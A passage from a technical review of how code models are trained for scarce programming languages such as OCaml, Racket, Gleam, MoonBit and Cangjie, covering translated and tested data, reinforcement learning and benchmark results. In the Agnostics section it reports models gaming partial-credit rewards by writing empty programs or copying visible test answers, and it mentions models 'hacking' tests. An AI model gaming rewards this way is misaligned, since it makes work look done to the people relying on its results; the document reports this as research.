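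The two languages with the fewest files, Bash and Go, gained nothing from the mixture, but their scores are too unreliable to show that synthetic data helps common languages more. The Bash scores are close to zero throughout. The Go scores are implausible, since a model that solves less than a third of the problems in C++, JavaScript and Java is unlikely to solve three-quarters of them in Go. The testing program may have counted some failures as passes. The Java scores are also inconsistent, since the model trained on CodeDev alone is listed at 23.0% in one part of the results and 0.0% in another.

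We therefore don't know whether scarce languages gain as much as common ones. None of the 15 languages is nearly as scarce as OCaml, and the scarcer ones, such as Rust and Swift, have no scores. Rewriting also can't correct a shortage, because it produces only one file from each original. Stack-Edu has about 1.8 million Python files with grades from 4 to 6 but only 80,000 such Rust files, partly because the grader gave 71% of Rust files a grade of 7 or more, compared with 30% of Python files. Generating several tasks from each file, as CodeDev does, produces more data from a small supply.

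### The large corpus behind the small one

Every corpus in this section was produced with the help of a model that had already been trained on an enormous amount of text and code. This model is called the teacher, and the model trained on its output is called the student. phi-1 was trained on 7 billion tokens, but GPT-3.5 wrote its exercises and GPT-4 graded its files. When Llama-3.3-70B replaces a slow algorithm in a file with a fast one, the fast algorithm comes from Llama's own training data. The counts of 7 or 16 billion tokens don't include the teachers' training data.

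SwallowCode and CodeAlchemy also started from pretrained models. CodeAlchemy's model had already been trained on 12 trillion tokens, so even the longest run added only 5% to that total. These experiments show that good data improves a model already trained on a large corpus, but they are not evidence that a small corpus can replace a large one. phi-1 is better evidence for that because it was trained from scratch.

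The teacher model may also pass on knowledge of the tests. HumanEval came out in 2021, and Llama-3.3-70B was trained on text up to December 2023, so its training data very likely included the problems. The Tokyo team found no close copies of HumanEval problems in SwallowCode. It also tested for subtler leaks with a newer benchmark, but only for its mathematics corpus.

There are two reasons not to dismiss these results as copying. First, phi-1 slightly outscored GPT-3.5 on HumanEval (50.6% to 47%), even though Gunasekar and colleagues found many errors in the text that GPT-3.5 had written. Second, a teacher need not be large. In *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026), Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues had Gemma 3 models of five sizes rewrite the same web pages, then trained identical students on the results. The students' average score on 12 benchmarks rose from 13.8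 to 15.3 when the teacher grew from 270 million to 1 billion parameters. Larger teachers, up to 27 billion parameters, did not raise it further. The benchmarks covered general knowledge, reading and mathematics, not code.

This suggests that much of the benefit comes from the form of the text, such as a page rewritten as a worked problem, which a small model can produce. But it doesn't settle the question, because Niklaus and colleagues varied the size of the teacher model and not the size of its training corpus, and even a small model can be trained on a huge corpus.

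To separate the two, a researcher would train several teachers of equal size on, say, 10 billion, 100 billion and a trillion tokens, with the same mixture of text and nothing that resembles the tests. Each teacher would rewrite the same raw files under the same instructions. Separate students, with no earlier pretraining, would then train on each rewritten corpus, on the raw files, and on a copy of the raw files reformatted by an ordinary program that adds no knowledge. Every student would train on the same number of tokens.

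If the students did equally well whichever teacher rewrote their files, clean form would be enough, and their success could be credited to the small corpus. If their scores rose with the size of the teacher's corpus, rewriting would mainly be a way to pass on the benefit of a large corpus cheaply. Teachers with little training might follow instructions badly and distort the comparison, so the researcher would have to check how many of the rewritten programs still ran. None of the teams discussed here ran this experiment, which would cost much more than their own.

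A cheaper version would remove a single language from the teacher's corpus and then have the teacher rewrite files in that language. This is close to the situation of scarce languages, in which the teacher has seen little code. *Agnostics* (2025) notes that the synthetic tasks and code models write in such languages are of low quality, and that models fine-tuned on them do badly. A Python developer can ignore the teacher's large corpus because someone else has already assembled it. No such corpus exists for OCaml, so a developer has to check what the teacher writes, for example by having it translate tested Python programs and keeping only the translations that pass the tests.

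## Teaching five scarce languages with translated and tested code: MultiPL-T

A model that writes poor OCaml may still be able to solve the same problem in Python, because it was trained on much more Python code. In *Knowledge Transfer from High-Resource to Low-Resource Programming Languages for Code LLMs*, Cassano, Gouwar and colleagues (2024) used that ability to make up for the shortage of code in other languages. They had a model translate Python functions into Julia, Lua, OCaml, R and Racket, tested the translations, and fine-tuned models on the ones that passed. The method, MultiPL-T, reuses the translator programs from the MultiPL-E benchmark.

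The experiments date from 2023 and 2024, and even the best models solved fewer than half of the HumanEval problems in any of the five languages. They are still useful because they compare ordinary public code with a similar amount of selected code in the same scarce language.

### How little code there was, and why

The team worked mainly with StarCoderBase, a family of open models trained on The Stack, a corpus anyone can inspect. After deduplication, The Stack held 64 GB of Python, about 1 GB of OCaml, and about 0.5 GB of Racket and Scheme, the language from which Racket descends. The largest model, with 15 billion parameters, generally did better in languages that made up more of the corpus.

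The amount of public code in a language is only loosely related to how well models write it, though. Giagnorio, Martin-Lopez and Bavota (2025), in *Enhancing Code Generation for Low-Resource Languages*, counted about 16,000 GitHub repositories with at least ten stars for each of Lua and R. Yet the six coding models they tested solved an average of 43.8% of HumanEval problems in Lua and 23.1% in R.

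Racket code was scarce in The Stack partly because its developers accidentally left .rkt, the usual extension for Racket programs, off their list of file extensions. The files they labeled as Racket were largely documentation. Programmers had published more Racket than StarCoderBase was trained on, so its poor Racket scores partly reflect bad collection. Cassano and colleagues used The Stack's Scheme code as a substitute instead of collecting the missing files.

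### Two remedies that failed

The easiest remedy for scarce code is to train on it again. This works for Python. StarCoder is StarCoderBase trained for about two more passes over the Python files in The Stack.

Cassano and colleagues tried the same with the 1-billion-parameter StarCoderBase. They trained one copy on all the Lua in The Stack, one on the OCaml and one on the Scheme, each for three more passes over its data. The OCaml and Racket scores barely rose. The Lua score fell, although The Stack has about ten times as much Lua as OCaml or Scheme.

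They then drew random samples from The Stack, each about as large as the translated dataset they would later build for that language, and trained for six passes. Lua and OCaml barely improved, and Racket got worse. A similar amount of translated code produced clear gains in all three languages, so for a scarce language the kind of code mattered much more than the amount, at least in fine-tuning.

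The natural code may have done so little for two reasons. The files were already in the model's pretraining data, so training on them again could have added nothing new. Ordinary files also contain few functions that pair a description with self-contained code, which is the format HumanEval tests. The experiment doesn't separate these two explanations. The Racket result is the weakest of the three because the model was trained on Scheme code.

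The other remedy is self-instruction. A developer shows a model a few hand-written programs, has it write many more, and trains it on the output. This has worked well in Python, but it depends on the model already writing decent programs in the language.

Cassano and colleagues showed the 15-billion-parameter StarCoderBase five hand-written Racket functions and had it write five more. They judged four of the new ones faulty:

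- One split a string in a way that leaves empty pieces, then tried to turn the pieces into numbers.
- One meant to read a digit but used a function that returns the character's numeric code, which for "1" is 49.
- A test for prime numbers made no mathematical sense and called two functions that it did not define.
- A function that adds up the palindromes in a list called a helper, `is-palindrome?`, that it did not define.

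Rejecting the palindrome function was a little harsh, because it works alongside the five hand-written examples, which include the `is-palindrome?` function it needs. But it would appear on its own in a training set, where it would fail, so the researchers had a reason to reject it. Five functions are a tiny sample, but a full round of self-instruction in Racket also gave poor results.

### Choosing Python functions and testing them

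MultiPL-T starts from Python functions that people wrote, so the model doesn't have to invent programs in a language it handles poorly. The researchers filtered these functions strictly because every later step takes a lot of computing.

| Step | Functions left |
|---|---|
| All Python functions in The Stack | 22,311,478 |
| Has a description | 5,359,051 |
| Passes a type checker and returns a value | 459,280 |
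| Has no "to do" notes and does not match a benchmark problem | 432,361 |
| Has at least one working test | 157,767 |
| Tests run at least 90% of its lines | 133,168 |

The type checker removed the largest proportion. It rejected anything that used code from outside Python's standard library, which an OCaml or Racket version could not rely on.

The tests had to be written before the translations, because a model that writes bad Racket will also write bad Racket tests, and nobody could tell whether the program or the test was at fault. So the 15-billion-parameter StarCoder wrote the tests in Python, a language it handles well. For each function it produced five independent sets of tests, each test checking that a certain call returns a certain value. The researchers ran every test on the original function and discarded those that failed, leaving a median of seven tests per function.

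A test that passes in this way records what the function does, which may differ from its description. The paper's example is a function described as counting the letter X whose code counts Y. Some of the model's tests will match the description and fail, which makes the function more likely to be dropped for lack of tests. Others will match the code and pass. The tests are therefore good evidence that a translation behaves like the Python original, but weaker evidence that the original was right.

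The tests also help determine types, which OCaml needs and Python functions often lack. If one test passes `1` to a function and another passes `None`, Python's "no value", the argument must be an optional integer. The OCaml test must then use `Some 1` instead of `1`.

### Translating by trial and error

For each function, Cassano and colleagues gave StarCoderBase a prompt in the target language with the function's header, its description in a comment, and the original Python in another comment. The model then wrote 50 translations, or 100 for OCaml, where it failed more often.

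Making so many attempts lets a weak model produce good data. If only one translation in 50 is correct, the chance of getting at least one correct translation is about 64% with 50 attempts (1 − 0.98⁵⁰) and about 87% with 100. The method relies on tests to identify the correct translations. MultiPL-E's translator converts these tests from Python and reports an error for any it cannot convert.

In a trial with 1,000 functions, including the original Python in the prompt raised the share of functions with at least one working translation from 34.7% to 56.8% in Racket and from 51.4% to 68.5% in Lua. In OCaml the share fell slightly, from 26.1% to 23.9%. The researchers guess that the Python misleads the model there because OCaml is less like Python than Racket and Lua are.

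Functions without a working translation drop out of the dataset, so the training data over-represents functions that are easy to translate from Python. It is likely to lack whatever is distinctive about OCaml or Racket.

A function could also have several working translations, and the researchers kept those that were different enough from each other. They removed comments and compared the programs with ROUGE-L, a score based on the longest series of tokens that two texts share in the same order. If a pair scored above 0.6, they discarded one of the two. For example, two 50-token programs that share 35 tokens in the same order score 35/50, or 0.7, so one would be discarded.

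This left 37,592 functions in R, 40,510 in Racket, 43,401 in OCaml, 45,000 in Julia and 48,194 in Lua. Producing them took almost 10,000 hours on Nvidia A100 chips, nearly three times as long as all the fine-tuning in the project. But each dataset has to be produced only once, and anyone can use it to train other models.

### What the models gained

The team fine-tuned a separate copy of each model for each language. The table shows the pass@1 percentages of StarCoderBase and Meta's Code Llama on the translated HumanEval before and after fine-tuning.

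| Model | OCaml | Racket | R | Julia | Lua |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCoderBase, 1 billion parameters | 1.5 → 9.7 | 4.7 → 11.3 | 5.4 → 8.9 | 11.3 → 15.6 | 12.1 → 17.3 |
| StarCoderBase, 15 billion | 6.9 → 19.9 | 11.8 → 21.0 | 10.2 → 17.3 | 21.1 → 35.2 | 26.6 → 31.0 |
| Code Llama, 34 billion | 18.3 → 27.4 | 15.9 → 29.1 | 18.2 → 25.5 | 31.8 → 43.5 | 38.1 → 43.9 |
| Code Llama, 70 billion | 23.2 → 29.3 | 21.9 → 33.1 | 23.0 → 28.5 | 41.9 → 44.5 | 41.7 → 44.9 |

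Every score rose, but some of the smaller gains may be partly due to how the researchers chose which results to report. They tested each model after every pass over its data and reported the best of seven or ten noisy scores, which exaggerates the improvement. This could easily explain a gain of two or three points, like those of the largest model in Julia and Lua, but not a gain of thirteen points.

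OCaml and Racket, the scarcest languages, gained the most in relative terms. The 15-billion-parameter model nearly tripled its OCaml score and raised its Racket score by 78%, compared with 17% for Lua. In percentage points, the gains matched scarcity less closely, and that model's largest gain was in Julia.

The model's Python score helps to explain the pattern. StarCoderBase solved 30.6% of the problems in Python, including many that it failed in OCaml. On those problems, it mostly lacked command of OCaml. Its OCaml score was almost 24 points below its Python score, and fine-tuning recovered 13 of those points. Its Lua score was only four points below its Python score, so there was little to recover.

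The same explanation fits the speed of learning. When Cassano and colleagues trained the smallest model on 25,000 examples in each language, its OCaml and Racket scores jumped after a single pass, while its Lua score improved more slowly. A model that hardly knows a language's syntax can learn a lot from any correct program, but one that already knows the syntax needs many more examples to improve.

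In Julia, however, the fine-tuned model solved 35.2% of the problems, more than in Python, so part of the gain must have another source. The most likely one is that the training examples have the same form as HumanEval's problems. But form alone was not enough, since fine-tuning on the original Python functions brought no gain.

A 15-billion-parameter model also produced data that improved a 70-billion-parameter model, even though the teacher had read very little OCaml and wrote it worse than the student did. The useful information came from the Python functions and from the tests, which picked out the teacher's rare successes. The students were not simply absorbing a better model's knowledge of OCaml, as phi-1 may have absorbed GPT-3.5's knowledge of Python.

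### Python habits in Racket and OCaml

Tests don't show whether a translated program is written in the usual Racket style or still follows Python's, so Cassano and colleagues checked this by hand. They based their marking scheme on the official Racket style guide and their experience of grading student work. A program started with 15 points and lost up to three for looping where Racket programmers would use recursion, up to two for nesting `if` expressions where one `cond` would do, and less for faults such as long lines or useless variables.

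Two experienced Racket teachers graded 70 programs without knowing which model had written them. The programs were solutions to the 35 HumanEval problems that the 1-billion-parameter StarCoderBase could solve both before and after fine-tuning. The average grade fell from 89.5% before fine-tuning to 85.2% after. Where the fine-tuned model did worse, it often nested conditionals or wrote loops, as a Python programmer would.

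The effect is small. The original model wrote the better program for 17 problems and the fine-tuned model for eight, and a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about one time in nine. Fine-tuning also improved some programs. The fine-tuned model sometimes used Racket's list functions where the original used `car` and `cdr`, old Lisp commands that lose marks under the grading scheme. Cassano and colleagues consider the trade-off worthwhile because the fine-tuned model solved more than twice as many problems. But they graded only the smallest model, and nobody knows whether a larger one would follow Python's style more closely.

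Fine-tuning on isolated functions may also make a model worse at writing code that fits into a larger program, a risk the standard benchmark could not reveal. The researchers wrote 14 new problems in which the model had to use types, helper functions or libraries supplied with the task. After fine-tuning, the 15-billion-parameter model's score rose from 28.4% to 41.3% in Racket and slightly in Lua, but fell from 50.6% to 42.9% in OCaml. The model may have overfitted to standalone functions, though with 14 problems the drop amounts to only about one problem. The researchers suggest mixing ordinary code into the fine-tuning data, but they did not test this.

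Models that solve more problems still often write functional languages as if they were Python or Java. *Perish or Flourish?* counted how many solutions to 721 LeetCode problems used imperative patterns, such as variables that change their value. In OCaml, the share of programs with these patterns was 57% for GPT-3.5, 42% for GPT-4o and 80% for GPT-5, while the share of problems solved rose from 9.4% to 36.2% to 52.2%. GPT-5's correct OCaml programs also passed automatic style checks less often than GPT-4o's (44% against 61%).

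The paper suggests that the models "hack" the tests by using imperative shortcuts to get a correct answer. Another possible explanation is that GPT-5 also solved harder problems, and some contest problems are much easier to solve with an array that the program can change. The paper's method was also rough, since it relied on keyword searches and, for Haskell, counted ordinary features such as frequent "if" expressions. The count of references and assignments in OCaml is more convincing.

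After one round of repair using the style checker's feedback and a list of instructions, 91% of GPT-5's correct OCaml programs were clean, and the number of correct programs rose from 376 to 391. So the model had learned the better style from its corpus but did not use it by default.

### The same data on newer models

MultiPL-T's data remained useful for at least one more generation of models. Fine-tuning on the Racket dataset raised the 15-billion-parameter StarCoder2 from 22.4% to 29.7% and the 33-billion-parameter DeepSeek Coder from 23.3% to 36.6%. The first result is surprising because StarCoder2's pretraining corpus already included the MultiPL-T datasets. A few tens of thousands of functions probably have little effect among trillions of tokens, and the model apparently learned more from the same functions when it trained on them last and separately.

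Giagnorio and colleagues got less favourable results when they independently fine-tuned five open models on the R and Racket datasets. The smallest, with 1 billion parameters, improved substantially. Results for models with 7 and 13 billion parameters were mixed, and DeepSeek Coder 33B got worse in both languages. For the larger models, putting examples or hints about the language in the prompt was safer than fine-tuning.

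Giagnorio and colleagues think that the datasets were too small to update so many parameters usefully. That is hard to reconcile with the results above, in which the same Racket data improved a model of the same family and size. The difference in starting models seems a more likely cause. The MultiPL-T team fine-tuned the base version of DeepSeek Coder, which had only been pretrained, whereas Giagnorio and colleagues used the version that its developers had already tuned to follow instructions. That version solved 33.1% of the Racket problems before any further training, nearly as many as the base version did after MultiPL-T. It therefore had less room to improve, and more training on plain functions may have disrupted what it had already learned.

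The gap has narrowed, and the best results in scarce languages now overlap with those in common languages. In *No Resource, No Benchmarks, No Problem?*, Giagnorio, Martin-Lopez and Bavota (2026) gave four models from 2024 and 2025 the same 227 hard problems in several languages. Depending on the model and language, the models solved 59% to 89% of the problems in Python and Java, and 27% to 84% in Julia, Lua, R, Racket and Haskell.

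### Learning from the model's own attempts

Two of the MultiPL-T researchers, Carolyn Jane Anderson and Arjun Guha, later worked on *Agnostics*, which replaces translation with reinforcement learning, where a model attempts a task many times and training makes the successful attempts more likely. The paper lists three weaknesses of the older method: only about 30% of the Python functions produced a working translation, every new language needed its own program to convert the tests, and Python's data types could lead to unnatural code in the target language.

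*Agnostics* avoids all of these by running whole programs and checking their output. Each task describes some input and what the program should print, so the same tests work in any language. Adding a language takes a few lines of configuration that specify how to install it and run a program. The model earns a reward of 1 if its program passes every test and 0 otherwise. The researchers tried giving partial credit, but models learned to earn it by writing empty programs or copying the answers to the visible tests.

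They trained a separate copy of Qwen 3 4B, a small open model from Alibaba, for each language on 5,369 programming-contest problems. On different contest problems, pass@1 rose from 11% to 23% in Lua, from 10% to 22% in Julia, from 10% to 15% in R, from 1% to 7% in OCaml, and from 0% to 15% in Fortran.

In the Fortran run, the model needed trial and error during training. Before reinforcement learning, only 0.09% of its programs for the training problems passed, 158 in all, so collecting successes beforehand, as MultiPL-T does, would have yielded almost no training data. During reinforcement learning, the model wrote about 11,400 working programs in the same number of attempts because it improved as it went. Fine-tuning it instead on 1,987 Fortran solutions from a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4, brought it to only 3%.

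These results show that a model can learn a scarce language from its own output if tests filter out the bad programs, even if its first attempts are almost always wrong. Self-instruction failed in Racket because it had no such filter. *Selective Left-Shift* (2026) combines this approach with fine-tuning in Julia and Ballerina, a language for network services. The model attempts a problem, then corrects its program using errors from the compiler and the tests. It is fine-tuned on the corrected programs and then trained with reinforcement learning. In one example, the model first used a pattern from more common languages, but after a single retry it solved the problem the way Julia programmers do.

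*Agnostics* also supports the idea that models mostly lack command of a scarce language. Claude Sonnet 4 classified the bugs in the paper's OCaml programs from before and after training. The share with syntax errors fell from 55% to 35%, and the share that misused built-in functions fell from 60% to 32%. The share with logic errors rose from 18% to 25%, probably because simpler mistakes hid them less often.

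But reinforcement learning doesn't help every scarce language. *Bootstrapping Niche Multilingual Code Translation via Reinforcement Learning with Execution-Based Verifiable Supervision* (2026) applied it to translation from six languages into 25 others. The table shows the percentage of translations that passed their tests.

| Target language | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Ruby | 29.9 | 86.8 |
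| Julia | 40.5 | 78.9 |
| Lua | 26.7 | 76.4 |
| Perl | 9.2 | 67.8 |
| Clojure | 33.3 | 37.4 |
| OCaml | 32.0 | 35.1 |
| Racket | 29.5 | 27.0 |

Ruby is a popular language, so the model probably knew it despite the low starting score. Most of the improvement came from programs that had previously failed before they could run. In Ruby, Perl and Lua, training seems to have brought out knowledge that the model already had.

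OCaml, Clojure and Racket started at about the same level and barely improved. The paper suggests that the model knew too little of these functional languages, or that it still failed to produce output in the required format. If it knew too little, practice is a poor remedy, and correct examples like MultiPL-T's may work better. MultiPL-T's largest relative gains were in OCaml and Racket, but it used older and much weaker models, and nobody has tried both methods on the same model.

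## Languages with almost no public code: Gleam, MoonBit and UCLID5

Although public code in OCaml and Racket is scarce, models have still trained on a good deal of it. In languages that hardly existed when the models' developers collected the training data, models fail at first, but they improve a great deal with a tiny amount of code, or with a manual and a compiler, because they already have many of the skills they need from other languages. The amount of code in a language therefore doesn't fully determine how well a model writes it.

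### Gleam and MoonBit without help

Gleam, a functional language for programs that do many things at once, reached version 1 in March 2024. The compiler for MoonBit, a general-purpose language aimed at cloud services, came out in December 2024. In July 2025, GitHub had about 2,900 Gleam repositories and 400 MoonBit ones, compared with 22,200 for Racket and 21.5 million for Python.

Giagnorio and colleagues chose Gleam and MoonBit to represent the languages that companies create for their own use. They translated 154 HumanEval problems, 355 MBPP problems and 227 hard problems from McEval, a benchmark that covers 40 languages. ChatGPT drafted the translations, but it was so weak in both languages that the researchers had to make major corrections to the tests. Gleam's creator, Louis Pilfold, checked 50 of the problems and found no major faults.

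They then tested GPT-4o, o3-mini, Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B and Qwen 3 32B. On HumanEval and MBPP, the four models solved between 5% and 20% of the problems in the two languages. None solved more than 1.1% of the hard problems, although all four solved at least 28% of the same problems in Racket.

Even the scores on the easy problems overstate how well models can write MoonBit. One MBPP problem asks for the volume of a cube, and the prompt supplies the first line of the MoonBit function. The model only has to write `return l * l * l;`, which would also work in Java.

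Most of the failures were syntax errors, which made up about two-thirds of GPT-4o's failures in Gleam and MoonBit and up to 90% of o3-mini's in Gleam. In better-known languages the share was typically below 10%, though about 30% in Java.

### What each remedy added

The easiest remedy is to put information about the language in the prompt. Adding five similar functions raised Qwen 2.5 Coder's score on the hard problems from 0.4% to 1.3% in Gleam and from 0.9% to 5.8% in MoonBit. Adding relevant passages from the official documentation instead raised the scores to 0.9% in Gleam and 7.1% in MoonBit.

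These searches might have missed something the model needed, so Giagnorio and colleagues also wrote a short manual for each language that covered everything the benchmark problems require. A real user could not write such a manual without knowing the problems in advance, so the result is roughly the best this model could do with documentation in its prompt.

The researchers also trained on the little public code they could find. After removing files that overlapped with the benchmarks, they had 28.3 million tokens of Gleam and 13.7 million of MoonBit, including documentation. The StarCoder 2 data that Hugging Face used to build Stack-Edu has about 1,800 times as much Python as they had Gleam. Further pretraining used all of their data, while fine-tuning used only the functions that came with a description, 3.6 million tokens of Gleam and 0.5 million of MoonBit.

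Further pretraining can damage a model's ability to follow instructions, so the researchers applied it to the base version of Qwen 2.5 Coder, which its developers had not yet tuned to follow them. They then restored that ability by arithmetic on the model's weights, another name for its parameters:

new weights = base weights after Gleam training + (instruction-tuned weights − original base weights)

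For example, if a weight is 0.50 in the base model, 0.53 after the Gleam training and 0.48 in the instruction-tuned version, the new weight is 0.53 + (0.48 − 0.50) = 0.51. This takes almost no compute because it needs no further training.

The table gives pass@1 in percent for Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B.

| Remedy | Gleam, HumanEval | Gleam, hard problems | MoonBit, HumanEval | MoonBit, hard problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
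| None | 6.5 | 0.4 | 11.0 | 0.9 |
| Made-to-measure manual in the prompt | 15.6 | 1.8 | 32.5 | 6.6 |
| Fine-tuning on described functions | 24.7 | 3.0 | 34.7 | 10.9 |
| Further pretraining | 33.0 | 12.5 | 41.6 | 25.9 |
| Further pretraining, then the weight arithmetic | 56.2 | 26.1 | 50.7 | 32.6 |

Without any help, the same model solved 31.6% of the hard problems in Haskell and 33.0% in Racket. Training on 13.7 million tokens of MoonBit therefore raised its MoonBit results to about the level it reached in two languages with far more public code. The comparison slightly favors MoonBit, because the model had no extra training in Haskell or Racket, but it is still hard to reconcile with the idea that only the amount of code matters.

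MoonBit also did better than Gleam on the hard problems, despite having half as much text. This may be because MoonBit looks more like Rust and Java, while Gleam has no loops and no `return` keyword, so patterns carried over from common languages are more likely to break a Gleam program.

Further pretraining on Gleam and MoonBit files, which were mostly new to Qwen, worked better than fine-tuning on a smaller set of neat examples. In the MultiPL-T experiments, more training on public OCaml and Lua files brought little or no gain, and the model's pretraining had already included those files. This suggests that ordinary code is useful the first time a model trains on it, though the two experiments also used models of very different sizes.

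The weight arithmetic did not always work so well. In the 8-billion-parameter Qwen 3, it raised the HumanEval score in Gleam from 18.6% to 51.9% but left the score on the hard MoonBit problems at about 20%. The number of MoonBit programs with syntax errors more than tripled, so the model seems to have become better at solving problems but lost some of the grammar it had just learned.

### UCLID5: writing Python and translating it

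An older approach avoids teaching the model the language. UCLID5 is a language for describing hardware and software as systems that move from one state to another, so that a program can check whether they behave as intended. UCLID5 has a few hundred public examples. In *Synthetic Programming Elicitation for Text-to-Code*, Mora, Wong and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo for UCLID5 programs 660 times, and none of the results followed the grammar.

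Mora and colleagues then asked for Python programs that used a verification library, without mentioning that the library did not exist. The answers were much more consistent. Many defined a class for the system, with one method describing what happens at each step, which is close to how a UCLID5 program works. The researchers therefore defined a small subset of Python in this style and wrote a translator from it to UCLID5.

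Models often stray outside the subset, so a repair program first replaces whatever the subset doesn't allow with holes. It then turns the remaining type rules into logical constraints and uses a solver to find the largest set that can all be true at once. Suppose a program declares `count` as a string of six bits but later sets it to the integer 0. These conflict, so the solver drops the declaration, and since the rest of the program treats `count` as an integer, it fills the hole with `integer`. The model fills any holes that the solver can't, and the cycle repeats up to five times.

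The researchers tested this on 33 problems from textbooks. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, 28 of the 33 programs (84.8%) passed the compiler's checks, and with GPT-4 Turbo, 24 did. The best conventional method, putting three examples in GPT-4 Turbo's prompt, produced four programs that passed. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on 317 UCLID5 programs produced two, and showing the models their compiler errors produced none.

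But a program can compile and still describe the wrong system. One of the researchers graded the programs from 1 to 5 on whether they described the right one. With GPT-4 Turbo, 19 of the 33 problems got a program graded 4 or 5. With the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo, 14 did, although more of its programs compiled. The translator could give either model's programs valid grammar, but it couldn't make up for a model misunderstanding the task.

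It also couldn't supply concepts that Python lacks. One traffic light program worked except that it declared a pedestrian's arrival as a system variable. UCLID5 has a separate kind of variable for things outside the system's control, such as a pedestrian's arrival.

### Reading the manual and running the code

The strongest coding agents came up with a similar method by themselves. Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026), in *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, gave six agents 80 short problems in each of four deliberately strange languages, taken from *EsoLang-Bench* (2026). Brainfuck programs, for example, are written with eight single-character commands that move along a row of memory cells and change them. The agents could run their programs as often as they liked, and had three attempts at the hidden tests for each problem.

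GPT-5.4 solved 99.7% of the problems and Claude Opus 4.6 solved 86.9%, while the other four agents solved between 11% and 66%. In Brainfuck, the two best agents mostly wrote Python programs that printed the Brainfuck code. When Sharma and colleagues forbade this, GPT-5.4 solved 29 of the 80 problems instead of 79, and Opus 4.6 solved 27 instead of 64.

Telling weaker agents about the method helped little. Giving them ready-made Python helper code raised the number of problems solved from 12 to 64 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 5 to 53 for GPT-5.4 mini, but only from 4 to 7 for Claude Haiku 4.5. So Sonnet and GPT-5.4 mini could use the tools but had trouble building them.

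These are tiny languages with almost no libraries, which makes them easier to learn from a description than Gleam or OCaml. *Bridging the Knowledge Void* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) is a better test of a realistic language. It uses Cangjie, a statically typed language that Huawei released in June 2024. The paper's agent can browse and search the official documentation, run pieces of code, and check a finished program against public tests. It is scored on a separate set of private tests.

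The table gives the percentage of 155 translated HumanEval problems that each model solved.

| Model | No help | Repeated searches of the documentation | Agent that searches and runs code |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 3.2 | 47.1 | 63.2 |
| Qwen3-Max | 7.7 | 52.9 | 73.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 45.2 | 65.8 | 81.9 |

Documentation helped far more here than it had in Gleam, probably because these models are much stronger and could search several times before answering. Being able to run code also helped. When Shen and colleagues removed that ability from Qwen3-Max, its score fell from 73.6% to 53.6%, hardly better than with search alone.

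A model fine-tuned on Cangjie code solved only 34.8%, and the researchers conclude that learning a language while using it works better than fine-tuning. The comparison is unfair because the fine-tuned model had 6.7 billion parameters and was much weaker than the other three to begin with.

### Training on test results in place of example code

An agent that learns Cangjie from its manual has to learn it again for the next problem. Reinforcement learning makes the improvement permanent by storing it in the model's weights, and it requires problems with tests but no example code.

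Chou and colleagues built such a set, AutoCodeInstruct, from their AutoCodeBench pipeline's surplus problems. It has 37,000 problems in 20 languages, and DeepSeek-V3 solved each in 40% to 80% of its attempts. They trained Qwen2.5-Coder-32B in two stages. The first used only problems that the model sometimes solved, and the second added problems that it had failed all 15 times, with twice as many attempts at each. The model's score on AutoCodeBench rose from 35.8% to 38.3% after the first stage and 41.6% after the second.

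That test came from the same pipeline as the training problems, so part of the gain may come from the model's familiarity with the test's style. On three outside benchmarks the gains were smaller, between 1.6 and 4 points. The published results don't break the gains down by language, so it's unclear from them whether Racket improved more than Python.

Fine-tuning the same model on DeepSeek-V3's correct solutions brought it to 41.9%, about the same as reinforcement learning. Without further training, the original model reached 47.4% after three rounds of seeing its error messages and trying again. Those messages probably came from the tests that decide the score, in which case they gave the model hints that a programmer's assistant would not have.

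In *Agnostics*, by contrast, reinforcement learning in Fortran easily beat fine-tuning on Claude Sonnet 4's solutions, probably because Sonnet 4 itself solved only 12% of the Fortran test problems. For a scarce language, there may be no strong model to learn from, and a model's own tested attempts may be the best training data available.

A model has to succeed sometimes before it can learn from success. *Agnostics* got around this by having OpenAI's o3 read a batch of faulty programs and write 10 to 20 sentences of advice about the language. The advice was in the prompt during training but not in the final test. A starting success rate of 0.09% in Fortran was enough for a model to learn from. The method did not help two smaller models, with 1.7 and 3 billion parameters, perhaps because contest problems were too hard for them in any language.

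By that standard, Gleam and MoonBit are within reach. The unmodified models solved between 0.2% and 1.1% of the hard problems, and far more of the easy ones. Giagnorio and colleagues did not try reinforcement learning. They also ruled out translating Python functions, as MultiPL-T does, because they thought models couldn't translate into such languages. That may be too pessimistic, since MultiPL-T needed only one success in 50 or 100 attempts. In Gleam, though, the successes might be mostly trivial functions.

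### What carries over from other languages

The skill that transfers best is working out what a program should do. The clearest evidence is the weight arithmetic. Qwen's instruction tuning almost certainly contained next to no Gleam, yet adding its effect to a model that had learned some Gleam raised the score on hard problems from 12.5% to 26.1%. The Cangjie results also support this, because models could find logic errors in Cangjie programs even though they could not write the language. Without help, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3-Max failed all 165 problems that asked them to translate Java into Cangjie. But when the prompt contained a Cangjie program with a single bug, they fixed 56% and 63% of the 32 programs, respectively.

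A model has to learn a language's syntax from data in that language, but it needs surprisingly little. After models were fine-tuned or pretrained further, syntax errors caused fewer than 20% of their failures in Gleam and MoonBit, close to the share in established languages. A compiler can partly substitute for this data by rejecting invalid programs until the model writes one that compiles.

Libraries take longer to learn. Qwen 2.5 Coder solved 70.6% of the hard problems in Python but only 32.6% in MoonBit, even after extra training. Most of the remaining failures were programs with correct grammar that crashed or gave a wrong answer, often on problems that the model can presumably solve in Python. Knowing an algorithm is evidently not enough if the model doesn't know which data structures and functions the language offers. In Cangjie, removing a tool that looks up what a given type can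 do cut Qwen3-Max's score from 73.6% to 57.4%. R poses a similar problem because it offers three ways to read input, only one of which works however the program is run. A model can therefore solve a contest problem in R and still fail every test.

These experiments provide the least evidence about idiom, but Pilfold's review of the Gleam problems offers a small clue. The researchers had studied Gleam, asked its community for help and checked their translations by hand, yet most of the suggestions from Pilfold, the language's creator, were still about style.

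## Removing flawed functions and seeing what the model then writes

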